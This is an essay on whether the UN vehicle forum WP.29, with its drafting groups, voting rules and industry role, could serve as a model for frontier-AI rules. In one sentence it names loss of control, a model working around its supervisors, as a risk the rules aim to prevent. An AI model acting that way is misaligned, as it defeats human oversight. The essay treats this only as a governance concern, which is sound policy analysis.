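# The UN vehicle regulation forum (WP.29) as a precedent for international rules on frontier AI

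## The UN vehicle forum and the question of rules for frontier AI

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is a United Nations body in Geneva where governments write common technical rules for road vehicles and their parts. Most people who deal with it still use its older name, WP.29 (Working Party 29). Its rules cover subjects such as brakes, lamps, seat belts, crash protection, exhaust gases and noise. The forum belongs to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), one of the UN's five regional commissions, but any UN member state may take part. Carmakers' associations and other non-governmental organisations may attend and advise, but only governments vote.

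In June 2026 the forum adopted rules for self-driving cars, with the support of the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. There is no equivalent forum for the most capable AI models. Could all or part of the method used to make the vehicle rules work for those models too?

### From a European working party to a world forum

The UN set up UNECE in 1947 to help rebuild Europe after the war, and Eastern and Western governments kept negotiating there on practical economic matters through the Cold War. An international convention on road traffic followed in 1949, and WP.29 was founded in 1952 (Erario 2013, in *Vehicle technologies to enhance road safety*). WP.29 began as a working party of European experts on the technical requirements of vehicles.

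These experts had a commercial problem to solve as well as a safety one. A manufacturer selling a lamp or a brake in another country could face a different requirement, a different test and a second official approval, even if both countries wanted the same level of safety. The 1958 Agreement gave European countries a common approval procedure to ease trade among them, according to *UN Vehicle Regulations*, an overview on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the forum's work. In the preamble to the revised treaty, published in the European Commission's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations* (2015), the parties still give reducing technical barriers to international trade as their aim.

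As the trade in cars grew, the same problem arose between continents. Heron, in *The work of the UNECE World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*, says that differing national requirements added complexity and cost for manufacturers and reduced choice for buyers in some markets. In Heron's account, governments discussing trade barriers in the 1980s identified WP.29 as the best place to harmonise vehicle rules. Heron represents the American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' association, and so has reason to stress cost. Still, the point is hard to dispute, and it explains a good deal about the forum, because it shows why the firms under its rules wanted those rules to be common.

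Membership of the 1958 Agreement spread as trade expanded. France and Sweden became the first parties in 1959. Hungary joined in 1960 and the Soviet Union in 1987, so the Cold War divide did not keep countries out. In November 1998, Japan became the first party from outside UNECE's region, and Australia, South Africa and New Zealand followed within four years. UNECE's official handbook, *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019), records that the working party took the name World Forum at its 120th session in March 2000.

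Six standing working parties now do most of the technical work. The most relevant here is GRVA, which handles automated, autonomous and connected vehicles. WP.29 created it in 2018 out of its old working party on brakes and running gear. GRVA prepared the rules for driverless cars within an institution that had more than sixty years of practice. A new forum for AI would start without an existing committee or institutional experience to build on.

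### Type approval and self-certification

Countries check vehicles against their rules in two different ways, and a headlamp shows the difference.

In Europe the lamp's maker needs type approval, a government authority's approval of a vehicle or part before it goes on sale. According to Rice (1992), then chief counsel of the American vehicle safety regulator, the maker delivers the product to a government body, which tests it and, if it passes, approves it and assigns it a code. The approval covers the design, so the maker can then mass-produce the lamp, but the authority must make sure that later lamps match the one it approved. The approval mark carries the letter E and a number for the country that gave the approval, such as 1 for Germany, 2 for France or 43 for Japan.

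The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the government checks afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, including standard number 108 on lamps. But it does not issue type approvals or certify products, as its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains. Rice gave the same answer to an inventor who wanted federal approval for a head restraint. Rice wrote that the manufacturer decides for itself what evidence it needs, whether test results, engineering analyses or computer simulations, provided it takes due care. NHTSA tests some of the products already on sale, investigates defects, and can seek a civil penalty of up to $27,168 for each violation.

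The lamp maker Hella told NHTSA that modern headlamp designs carry the American and European markings on the same lens. The two systems can therefore have compatible requirements for headlamps, even though they differ in who decides whether a lamp meets them, and when. Under self-certification, the government still writes the standard and can punish a manufacturer whose product fails it, so safety is not left to the manufacturer's discretion.

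This split is why WP.29 runs two main treaties, as Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level*, a European guide to the regulation of automated vehicles, points out. (A third, from 1997, concerns the periodic inspection of vehicles already in use.)

Under the 1958 Agreement, each country chooses which UN Regulations to apply and must accept the type approvals that other countries grant under those regulations. If France and Japan both apply the headlamp regulation, a headlamp approved under it in France needs no second approval in Japan.

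Under the 1998 Agreement, countries agree on global technical regulations (GTRs) but do not have to accept one another's approvals. A GTR takes effect in a country only through that country's own lawmaking, so the United States, China and India could join and keep their own systems of control.

### The automated driving rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted its rules for automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that do the whole driving task within stated conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum adopted the same technical requirements as a UN Regulation for countries that use the 1958 Agreement and as a GTR for those that use the 1998 Agreement. Broadly, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and demonstrate that its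 vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. There was again a commercial motive, as manufacturers had feared that self-driving cars developed for one market would be shut out of others, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Some of the people who prepared the rules think they matter outside the car industry. GRVA finished its work on the text in May 2026. The minutes, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), record statements by experts from Canada, China, Japan, the United States, the European Commission and OICA, the international association of carmakers. The experts recalled the effort to make the process inclusive and geographically balanced, and spoke of "its significance beyond the field of vehicle regulation". This is limited evidence, because negotiators who have just finished a long job tend to speak well of it, and the minutes don't mention AI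 models or name any other field. It is notable, though, that American and Chinese experts were both among the speakers.

The forum does deal with AI, but more narrowly. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal for a group that would write guidance on machine learning in vehicle safety systems. The proposal responds to a problem familiar in AI policy. Manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how the manufacturers had developed it. The proposal would not give WP.29 a role in regulating general-purpose models.

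### Frontier AI and the harms in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a headlamp or even a driving system, a general-purpose model has uses that its developer cannot fully list in advance. The same model can write software, answer a medical question and carry out a long series of tasks on a computer for its user. The category also changes as developers release stronger models, whereas a headlamp made twenty years ago still counts as a headlamp.

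Rules for frontier AI aim mainly to prevent harms so large that a recall or a court award afterwards would be a poor remedy. One source of such harm is misuse, in which someone uses a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into the computers that run a hospital or a power grid. Another is loss of control, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend and works around the people who are supposed to supervise it. A third is large-scale malfunction, since thousands of organisations may rely on one model and so share its flaws. A faulty brake design can also kill many people, but the deaths happen one crash at a time, which usually gives the regulator a chance to see the pattern and step in.

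Few people have explicitly advocated copying WP.29 for frontier AI. People who propose international institutions for AI more often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency or the UN body for civil aviation. There is no established debate about using the vehicle forum as a model, so anyone judging the idea has to work from the forum's own record and the wider literature on international AI institutions. The record is worth studying because governments that compete hard over cars and much else agreed in this forum on a safety rule for complex software.

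### Four tests

The vehicle forum's value as a model for frontier AI depends on whether rival governments sign on and whether the rules keep up with the technology, are independent of the firms they govern, and make products safer.

An international rule for frontier AI would achieve little if the United States or China stayed outside it. Both countries, along with the European Union and Russia, voted for WP.29's GTR on automated driving. Under the 1998 Agreement, a government that votes for a GTR must begin its domestic procedure for adopting it, but UNECE is explicit that the government keeps the right not to adopt it. Countries agree more easily to such a light obligation, so judging participation requires looking at what each country gave up as well as how many signed.

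How well a forum keeps up with technology depends partly on how often it can revise its texts, and WP.29 revises them constantly. Erario counted 100 amendments and three new regulations in 2012 alone. But much of this work concerns products that change slowly. The forum first regulated seat belts in 1970, and the belt in a new car today is recognisably the same device. Even with automated driving, regulators had some extra time, because, as UN News notes, the rules arrived a decade after early predictions of widespread driverless cars had failed to come true. Frontier AI developers release new models within months of one another, and a text that fits one generation may fit the next badly.

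Only governments vote in WP.29, but UNECE acknowledges that non-governmental organisations supply technical data, sometimes pay for tests, and sometimes propose the text of regulations. These organisations include carmakers' associations. Regulators of frontier AI would depend on developers at least as much, since developers hold the models and employ many of the people who understand them best. This contact is unavoidable and often useful, but a rule passes the test of independence only if governments can understand the firms' proposals well enough to refuse them, and sometimes do refuse them.

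The fourth test, whether products become safer, is easy to neglect because the forum tends to describe its success in terms of rules adopted. Erario's list of achievements includes anti-lock brakes in 1990, electronic stability control in 2008 and tyre pressure monitoring in 2010. Those are the dates of regulatory work, and they can't be used to work out how many lives it saved. Some manufacturers would have fitted the equipment anyway, or national governments would have required it. A treaty meant to remove trade barriers could also fully achieve that purpose without making roads any safer. With cars, researchers can look for an effect in the casualty figures, which UNECE put at 1.35 million deaths a year worldwide. The worst harms that people fear from frontier AI have not happened, so similar statistics would not show whether a rule had prevented one.

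## How working parties draft a rule and how countries vote on it

A vehicle rule starts in a group of experts and ends with a vote by governments, and most of the bargaining is over by then. The automated driving rules of June 2026 are a convenient example because they went through every stage and the minutes are public.

### From a mandate to a draft

In November 2023, WP.29 agreed that GRVA, its working party on automated vehicles, would develop a GTR and a UN Regulation on automated driving systems together by 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Regulatory approach for Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). The drafters were to build on the work of two earlier expert groups, one on what an automated vehicle must be able to do and one on how to validate that it can. The United Kingdom asked for a timeline that the drafters would have to report against. Because one of the texts was a GTR, the parties to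 the 1998 Agreement also had to authorise the project. *Proposal to develop a new UN GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom among the sponsors of the request for authorisation.

Decisions like these set a group's terms of reference, meaning what it may draft, by when and for whom. An informal working group, a temporary group of government and industry experts, did the drafting. Such a group is "informal" in that the UN's formal rules of procedure do not bind it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its members can meet as often as they like and argue over a paragraph without formally voting on it.

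The ADS informal group had one co-chair each from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Carmakers' associations helped to run the secretariat. Over two years the group held eleven hybrid meetings and twenty-four online ones. Its members worked from papers that governments and associations sent in. In the first week of October 2025, for instance, the United Kingdom proposed clearer wording on confirmatory testing, China proposed an editorial change to a definition, and the carmakers and parts makers proposed text for an annex, according to a list on GlobalAutoRegs.

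GRVA also ran a series of workshops, the first in June 2024 and the eighteenth in June 2026, on the parts of the two texts that had to differ. These included the UN Regulation's provisions on granting approvals, which do not belong in a GTR. One online workshop in March 2026 had 52 participants, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Netherlands and Australia acted as "ambassadors" between the workshops and the informal group. This division of labour was sensible because the engineers could write one set of safety requirements while other people worked out who would check compliance.

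### The square brackets of March 2026

UN drafters put square brackets around wording they have not settled. This lets the rest of a text move up to the next committee, but a text with brackets can still be delayed there. WP.29 put off an earlier text on automated driving, with brackets still in it, until its March 2018 session.

GRVA reviewed both drafts in January 2026 and sent them to WP.29. The main unfinished matter was the data recorder, which stores what an automated vehicle did before and during a crash. The British co-chair expected the remaining changes to fill a page or two, which the group would submit later as an informal document. According to GlobalAutoRegs' earlier *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026), the secretariat warned that finishing the text this way carried administrative and operational risks, and China's representative pointed out that an annex also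 needed attention.

In March the Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that the drafts still contained provisions in brackets. GlobalAutoRegs' *Orientation slides for the 20th ADS IWG and 17th GRVA ADS Workshop* (2026) explains that these came from drafting sessions held in February, and that the informal group now had to send GRVA a proposal for removing them. The drafters had also left a table cell empty where they had not yet written whether the recorder must keep camera images. The experts on data recording entered "mandatory" and required images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after.

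GRVA returned to the texts in Montreal in May. The experts found that the informal group had left out the content of a working paper that everyone had already agreed on, so they had to revise the drafts again.

Many of the changes to the draft between March and June were minor corrections. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists fixes to placeholders for the regulation's number (it became 185), missing full stops and misnumbered paragraphs. The drafters also changed the requirements on data recording and on fallback, which is what the system does when it can no longer keep driving. They had moved several of the harder questions out of the regulation altogether, so the removal of the brackets was not a late diplomatic breakthrough.

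### Two votes under different rules

The same delegates then voted in two committees. Parties to the 1958 Agreement vote in its Administrative Committee (AC.1), and parties to the 1998 Agreement vote in its Executive Committee (AC.3).

Each country has one vote in AC.1, and at least half of the parties must be present. Under the revised 1958 Agreement, a new UN Regulation needs a four-fifths majority of those present and voting. This vote "establishes" the regulation but does not adopt it. The UN Secretary-General then notifies every party, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. AC.1 passed the automated driving regulation in the last week of June 2026, so its six-month objection period could not end before late December.

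Blocking a rule used to take more objections. Under the previous version of the treaty, reprinted in UNECE's *1958 Agreement concerning the Adoption of Uniform Technical Prescriptions for Wheeled Vehicles* (2026), more than one-third of the parties had to object. In a body of sixty parties, a country opposed to a rule needed twenty allies then and needs twelve now. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan and Australia pressed for the four-fifths majority in 2014. Australia also wanted proxy voting, because some delegations found it hard to travel so far to meetings.

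The EU's voting weight explains their interest. The EU casts 27 votes, one for each member state. Blocking a new UN Regulation takes more than one-fifth of the votes, and 27 is more than one-fifth of any total below 135. The 1958 Agreement has far fewer parties than that, so the EU can block any new Regulation by itself, whereas Japan needs a coalition.

The EU settles how it will use those votes before its delegates reach Geneva. The Commission proposes a position, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopts it as a legal decision. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) is dated 1 June, ten days after GRVA finished in Montreal and three weeks before the session. It covered the automated driving rules and amendments to nearly a hundred existing regulations, and recommended voting for all of them. The delegates could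 accept minor technical changes without going back to the Council, but not substantive ones. A government that wanted the EU to agree to a substantive change therefore had to secure that agreement while the experts were still drafting.

AC.3 works by consensus, which the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) defines as a vote in which no party present and voting objects. One objection stops a GTR. The objector must explain its objection in writing within sixty days, or it counts as having voted in favour. No one judges whether the explanation is sound. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the three countries that abstained on automated driving in June 2026 did not affect the result.

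### How a country declines a rule

A party to the 1958 Agreement can prevent a new UN Regulation from entering into force for itself by notifying the Secretary-General that it disagrees with the regulation, or that it agrees but does not intend to apply it yet. A country that joins the treaty later can declare that it will not apply certain regulations, or that it will apply none; Cambodia made a declaration under this provision when it joined in February 2026. A party can also stop applying a regulation with one year's notice, or start applying a regulation with sixty days' notice.

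The default matters, though, because a government that already belongs to the treaty is bound by a new rule unless it objects in writing within six months.

Countries have less freedom to opt out of amendments. Only the parties that apply a regulation vote on amending it, again by a four-fifths majority, and an adopted amendment binds all of them, including those that voted against it. A government that objects to an amendment can avoid it only by leaving the whole regulation, with a year's notice. Opting out is therefore easiest at the start and becomes harder once a country's manufacturers depend on the rule. This would be important for frontier AI, where most rule-making would consist of amending rules that newer models had made outdated.

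Under the 1998 Agreement, a government that voted for a GTR can still decide not to adopt it, but it must notify the Secretary-General and give its reasons. If it hasn't decided, it must send a status report every year. These duties apply only to parties that voted in favour, so a government with doubts can avoid them by abstaining.

### Why engineers agree, and what they put off

Experts in these groups reach consensus more easily than diplomats usually do, partly because their mandates are narrow. A GTR must specify exactly which vehicles or parts it covers and how to test them. A delegate can't trade a concession on camera images for one on tariffs. The remaining questions tend to have answers in seconds or metres, so delegates can settle on a number between two proposals.

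The experts also meet repeatedly. Someone who bluffed at the informal group's session in Tokyo in December 2025 would have faced many of the same people in Seoul two months later. The experts can also examine the same evidence. When another informal group, on automatic emergency braking, met in November 2026, its members reviewed accident data and the performance of current systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They agreed that testing whether cars stop for pedestrians at night was a priority. Under the 1998 Agreement, a working party must also submit all the technical data it considered and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives, which makes it awkward to keep objecting without evidence.

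Agreement is easier to reach because every government can later decline to apply the result, so the good sense of engineers is not the only reason for it. The experts still do not always agree. In March 2022 the United States told WP.29 that draft guidelines on automated vehicles were not mature enough to become an official document, although the European Commission fully supported them.

Reaching consensus this way leaves some of the wording vague. UN Regulation No. 185 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". On 31 May 2026, less than a month before the vote, the United Kingdom was still proposing text to explain that phrase. Under its proposal, each manufacturer could choose among several approaches and would explain how it had determined and applied the concept, taking account of national differences. Chinese, EU and US delegates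 could all accept the phrase partly because it did not commit them to one measure of a good driver.

Explanations of this sort go into a guidance and interpretation document, which the workshops were still writing when the governments voted. In June 2026 the plan was for WP.29 to consider it officially in March 2027. The European Commission proposed that the guidance allow a manufacturer to close its file on a safety occurrence without carrying out every corrective action it had identified. That may be reasonable, since some fixes introduce new faults, but it is a safety decision that is not in the text countries voted on.

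The experts postponed other questions. At the Montreal meeting, a representative of the non-governmental organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts put the matter off until July. After the vote, experts were still discussing whether manufacturers must be able to explain the decisions of driving systems that use a single neural network to turn camera input into steering. Japan wanted to explore an amendment or new guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is arguably the hardest technical question about such vehicles, and it is the one closest to frontier AI.

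Postponing a question is defensible if someone returns to it later. WP.29 extended the informal group's mandate by three years, and the plan for its next phase includes at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029. If the group had disbanded after its first text, each country would have been left to fill these gaps in its own way.

### Who would sit in a drafting group for frontier AI

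An equivalent group for frontier AI would first need a mandate narrow enough for experts to handle. If the mandate were "make advanced AI safe", diplomats would have to get involved again. Specifying which tests a developer must run before releasing a model, and what records it must keep, is closer to the kind of task GRVA gives its groups. Even this would require defining which models are covered, and the argument about insects suggests that could take a long time.

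The government experts would come mainly from the public bodies that test AI models or supervise their developers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office. Few states have such bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten founding members, counting the EU as one, when governments launched it in November 2024. China was not among them, although Chinese institutions also test models.

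Ten parties would be enough to draft a rule. Six supplied the co-chairs for automated driving, and a group of that size for AI could include the United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and a country that mostly uses models developed elsewhere. Finding the right experts would be harder. Any car-producing country has engineers who can interpret a braking test, but a rule on frontier AI also requires people who understand pathogens and computer intrusion. In many governments those people work for defence or intelligence agencies, which may not want them to spend a week in Geneva discussing their work with counterparts from a rival power.

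Most countries would have no experts to send to a working party on frontier AI. The 1958 Agreement offers a partial solution: every party votes on new regulations, but only those with the technical competence may grant type approvals. Australia, for example, is a party but issues no type approvals. An AI agreement could likewise give every member a vote and let only governments with proven testing capacity assess models. The other members would still vote on technical texts they could not easily evaluate, and would probably follow a government they trusted.

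The choice of voting rule would matter more for frontier AI than it does for cars. Under a four-fifths rule with opt-outs, the members could pass a text over the objections of the United States or China, but the text would not apply to the country that objected. That is tolerable for headlamps but would defeat the purpose of rules on frontier AI, since so much of the development takes place in those two countries. Consensus would give each of them a veto, and so a reason to take part, but the text would be weaker. The 1998 Agreement dealt with a similar problem by naming the main producers in the treaty. It could enter into force with five parties if these included the European Community, Japan and the United States, and an easier condition applied only after fifteen months. An AI treaty could name the United States and China in the same way, though either could then delay the treaty by not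 joining.

### Drafting in the open with dangerous evidence

The vehicle forum's rules on openness would cause more trouble. Under the 1998 Agreement, the public must have access to all documents that a working party considers or generates in recommending a GTR. This is a good rule for crash tests, but for frontier AI it would mean that a group could not look at evidence that a model helps people make a biological weapon without publishing that evidence. Test questions may also be hazardous, because a good set shows which steps are difficult, and so may a working method of getting past a model's safeguards. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. The vehicle groups' usual way of meeting would need to change too, because most of the thirty-five meetings on automated driving took place online, and nobody should discuss material of this kind on a video call with fifty participants.

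One way around the problem is to publish the rule but keep the test questions secret. The public text would require a developer to test whether its model gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, and would specify who runs the test, what records the developer keeps and what happens after a bad result. National testing bodies would hold the questions. The automated driving rules are a somewhat encouraging precedent, since the Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that they depend less on strict pass-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management and evidence.

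But engineers could agree partly because they could look at the same data, and secrecy would prevent that. Two governments might adopt an identically worded rule but enforce it with a demanding test in one country and a weak one in the other, and neither could tell. They could find out by running their own secret tests on the same model and comparing only the results. The United States and China would be unlikely to give each other's institutes unreleased models for this purpose. But both can already download models whose developers have published the weights, the numerical values that make a model work, and could compare their tests on those. These models are usually less capable than the best ones, so the comparison would be more reliable for revealing a weak test than for showing that a test was good enough for the next frontier model.

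## How much influence manufacturers have on the rules

Carmakers and their suppliers sit beside the government delegates who draft WP.29's rules. Whether manufacturers attend, whether they write the text, and whether the rules would be different without them are separate questions, which critics conflate when they take the industry's presence as a sign that it writes its own rules. The forum's records are good evidence of attendance and authorship. Manufacturers' effect on the rules is harder to establish, because a firm can get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its lobbying.

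### Trade associations and engineering societies in the room

The three trade associations that matter most are OICA for carmakers, CLEPA for parts suppliers and IMMA for motorcycle makers. Formally, they have the same advisory standing as a road safety charity. Between six and fifteen non-governmental organisations usually attend a session, according to UNECE. To attend, an organisation normally needs accreditation from the UN's Economic and Social Council, but one without it can ask WP.29's coordinating committee for permission. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposals for amendments to the Rules of Procedure of the World Forum* (2017), this second route came out of discussions among governments.

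SAE International and IEEE are engineering societies that publish technical standards. Many of their members work for manufacturers, but unlike OICA, the societies do not represent manufacturers. The coordinating committee also admitted SAE China in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

Associations can also serve as secretaries of the groups that draft the rules. The American Automotive Policy Council (AAPC), which speaks for US carmakers, was secretary of the informal group that drafted the automated driving rules, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024). At the meeting recorded in those minutes, IEEE volunteered to provide the secretariat for a proposed group on AI in vehicles, and SAE International offered to share the job. Secretaries handle agendas, drafts and minutes.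 This clerical work lets an association see every text early and gives it some say in how the record describes an agreement. The minutes contain no sign that AAPC abused the position, and the group's six government co-chairs could check its work.

The forum relies on industry bodies for this labour, as an exchange in March 2026 showed. WP.29 was discussing which older regulations it should adapt for automated vehicles, including those for L6 and L7 vehicles, the small four-wheelers that regulators class with motorcycles. IMMA replied that its members did not make automated versions of these vehicles and saw no urgency. GlobalAutoRegs records that IMMA would not lead the work but wanted to be consulted. IMMA was entitled to refuse, but when governments expect an industry body to lead, work in which no manufacturer has a commercial interest may be delayed.

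### Who writes the papers

The table sorts the signed papers on UN Regulation No. 171 (R171) by type of author. R171 covers driver-control assistance systems, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver stays responsible for everything the car does. The papers come from GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* for 2023 and the matching lists for 2024 and 2025. The table leaves out 165 unsigned documents, most of them agendas, minutes and working drafts.

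| Author | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and EU bodies | 53 | 53 | 28 | 134 |
| Manufacturers, suppliers and their associations | 19 | 22 | 9 | 50 |
| Road safety and motoring groups | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Others, including two joint government and industry papers | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| All signed papers | 81 | 82 | 43 | 206 |

Governments and EU bodies wrote about two-thirds of the papers and industry about a quarter, which suggests that industry doesn't simply dictate the text. But the count probably understates industry's weight. CLEPA and OICA usually file together, so one paper represents most of the world's carmakers and their suppliers, while governments file separately and often disagree. Some of the government papers were also replies to industry ones.

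Governments also got independent evidence late. In January 2023 OICA and its academic partners presented a study of driving with hands off the wheel. Norway was unconvinced and filed comments on it in May and October. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's own scientific service, presented results from its proving-ground and public-road tests in May 2024, almost sixteen months after the industry study.

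### Driver assistance: what carmakers asked for and what they got

Even when a rule matches what industry wanted, industry may not be the reason. In November 2024 OICA told WP.29 that a new group on AI should not create requirements beyond those in existing AI laws. The group started work in August 2025, and by December its members were exchanging drafts of a guidance document, according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This was arguably a success for OICA, but the United States had also said at the November 2024 meeting that it could not support a group without specific objectives and that a full UN framework would be premature. Because such an important government was on the same side, it is impossible to tell how much OICA's intervention mattered.

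R171 is better evidence, because the industry's requests came years before the rule. Slides from December 2021 list the main requests: systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, systems that start manoeuvres such as lane changes themselves, and permission to operate in more kinds of environment (Bocharov, 2021).

Carmakers had pressed for automated lane changes on all roads, and in January 2025 they got part of what they wanted. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group that campaigns for safer roads, reports in *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) that GRVA would allow hands-off driving, and lane changes started by the system while the driver's hands were on the wheel, but only on motorways. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom wanted more data before anyone discussed combining the two features.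 Later that year governments deleted references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the regulation's original version, in case anyone read them as permission. The vote was 41 to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The restriction to motorways did not last. In January 2026 GRVA endorsed amendments that allow the two features together on motorways, and system-initiated manoeuvres on every type of road, including city streets, if the driver's hands are on the wheel. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objected that a driver watching the road may still not be paying attention. ETSC's automation specialist had earlier argued for banning these features until scientists agreed they were safe (Mütze, in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*). WP.29's voting committee adopted the amendments in June 2026, about seventeen months after the cautious first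 step.

According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before extending the regulation again. Norway asked much the same. The Russian chair of the drafting group answered that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. GRVA's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. Neither chair answered the question. GRVA adopted the text, with Norway recording a reservation because hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to full automation.

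The amendments carmakers sought also strengthen driver monitoring and require manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities. Japan had asked for changes too, proposing its own provisions on system-initiated manoeuvres in May 2024. The most plausible reading is that manufacturers largely decided what the group would discuss, and governments decided how quickly to agree and on what conditions.

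### Vehicle noise: a carmaker's text and a lost vote

The clearest case of manufacturers writing a rule comes from the long dispute over vehicle noise. According to Transport & Environment, a European group that campaigns for cleaner transport, Porsche designed a new UN standard for measuring car noise on OICA's behalf. The standard was to apply in 33 European countries. The test method matters as much as the limit, because a car can be quiet at the speed and engine load of the test and loud at others. Transport & Environment, which opposed the standard, predicted that cars would become noisier in ordinary driving. But there was a good reason to replace the old test. The Council of the EU (2013) noted that it did not reflect real driving in towns and underestimated tyre noise, when the Council was preparing to base EU law on a method from WP.29's noise group.

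The noise limits themselves were disputed separately. In 2011 the European Commission proposed cutting them by four decibels, which would remove more than half of the sound energy. TNO (2012), a Dutch research organisation, put the benefits of the strictest limits it examined at €326 billion and the costs at €10 billion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Difference between TNO and OICA Analysis for M1 Sub Categories* (2011) records that the German expert at the UN noise group offered a three-stage plan in September 2011 as a compromise between the environment, technical feasibility and cost to consumers. The campaign group Transport & Environment criticised Germany's proposals in *German ideas would lead to louder cars*, saying they would have let certain sports cars reach 100 decibels and given lorry makers fourteen years to achieve a cut of one decibel.

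Miroslav Ouzký, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the legislation, then circulated a compromise table of noise limits. Transport & Environment discovered that the document's author field named a Porsche employee. The environment committee voted down the compromise, which Greens/EFA, the Parliament's Green group, called the "infamous 'Porsche amendment'". But in February 2013 the full Parliament preferred Ouzký's approach to the Commission's four-decibel cut, according to Transport & Environment's *‘Scaremongering’ could lead to louder roads*. The vote was 401 to 228, with 22 abstentions (European Parliament's *Sound level of motor vehicles and of replacement silencing systems* (2013)).

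So an industry text had changed the Parliament's position, but that text did not become law. The final act, adopted in 2014 after negotiations with national governments, lowered the limits by four decibels for cars, vans and buses and by three for lorries, according to EUbusiness' *Noise emissions of motor vehicles* (2009, updated 2014). The opponents of the Commission's proposal lost on the size of the cut for cars.

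The manufacturers lost on noise limits in a public fight between elected politicians and ministers in Brussels, not in a technical group in Geneva. The campaign group Transport & Environment had wanted the EU to take noise limits away from UNECE entirely. One case can't prove that technical forums favour industry, but it does suggest that campaigners do better when a question moves from experts to politicians. This is awkward for WP.29 as a model, since its main attraction is that it keeps politics out.

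### Road safety and animal welfare groups

Campaign groups can attend the same meetings as OICA and read the documents WP.29 publishes, but their main obstacle is a shortage of staff. WP.29, its committees and its working parties meet for about 54 days a year, and the informal groups that do the drafting hold additional meetings. CLEPA and OICA can draw on engineers from every large manufacturer, whereas a safety group may have one specialist to follow the whole subject.

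ETSC has since turned to a more promising method, working with governments. In October 2026 it joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in proposing six changes to the new automated driving rules, with a seventh paper to explain them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Most concern the moment when a car hands control back to a person. For example, if the person has not properly engaged when the time runs out, the car would have to abandon the handover and bring itself to a safer condition, such as a stop. These are only proposals so far, but the backing of four governments will make them harder for other delegations to ignore than a paper from ETSC alone.

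Sentient Futures asked GRVA in May 2026 to count animals as road users, with mixed results. Experts pointed out that an annex to the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The postponed question came back in July in a different form. A paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposed that the guidance interpret "other road user" to include sentient beings that cannot be expected to follow traffic rules, such as children and animals. The manufacturer's safety case would then have to allow for their unpredictable behaviour. Companion papers proposed adding animals to the examples of driving situations and safety-relevant objects, including an animal underneath the vehicle.

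A small organisation with an unusual cause was therefore heard, and two months later its idea appeared as draft text. But by then the text had moved from a binding definition to a guidance document, where concessions are easier to make.

People outside the forum can also give their views through their own governments. In the United States, NHTSA asked the public to comment on the draft global regulation (*Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026)).

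### Expertise and capture

The case for letting manufacturers take part is strong, because they hold most of the data on how their products behave and have to build whatever the governments agree on. Officials working alone could demand a sensor that nobody can make reliably, or write a test that rewards the wrong design. Manufacturers can also estimate what a requirement would cost, although they have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

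Critics accuse manufacturers of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is most likely where technology changes quickly, firms know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, but only partly to the car industry.

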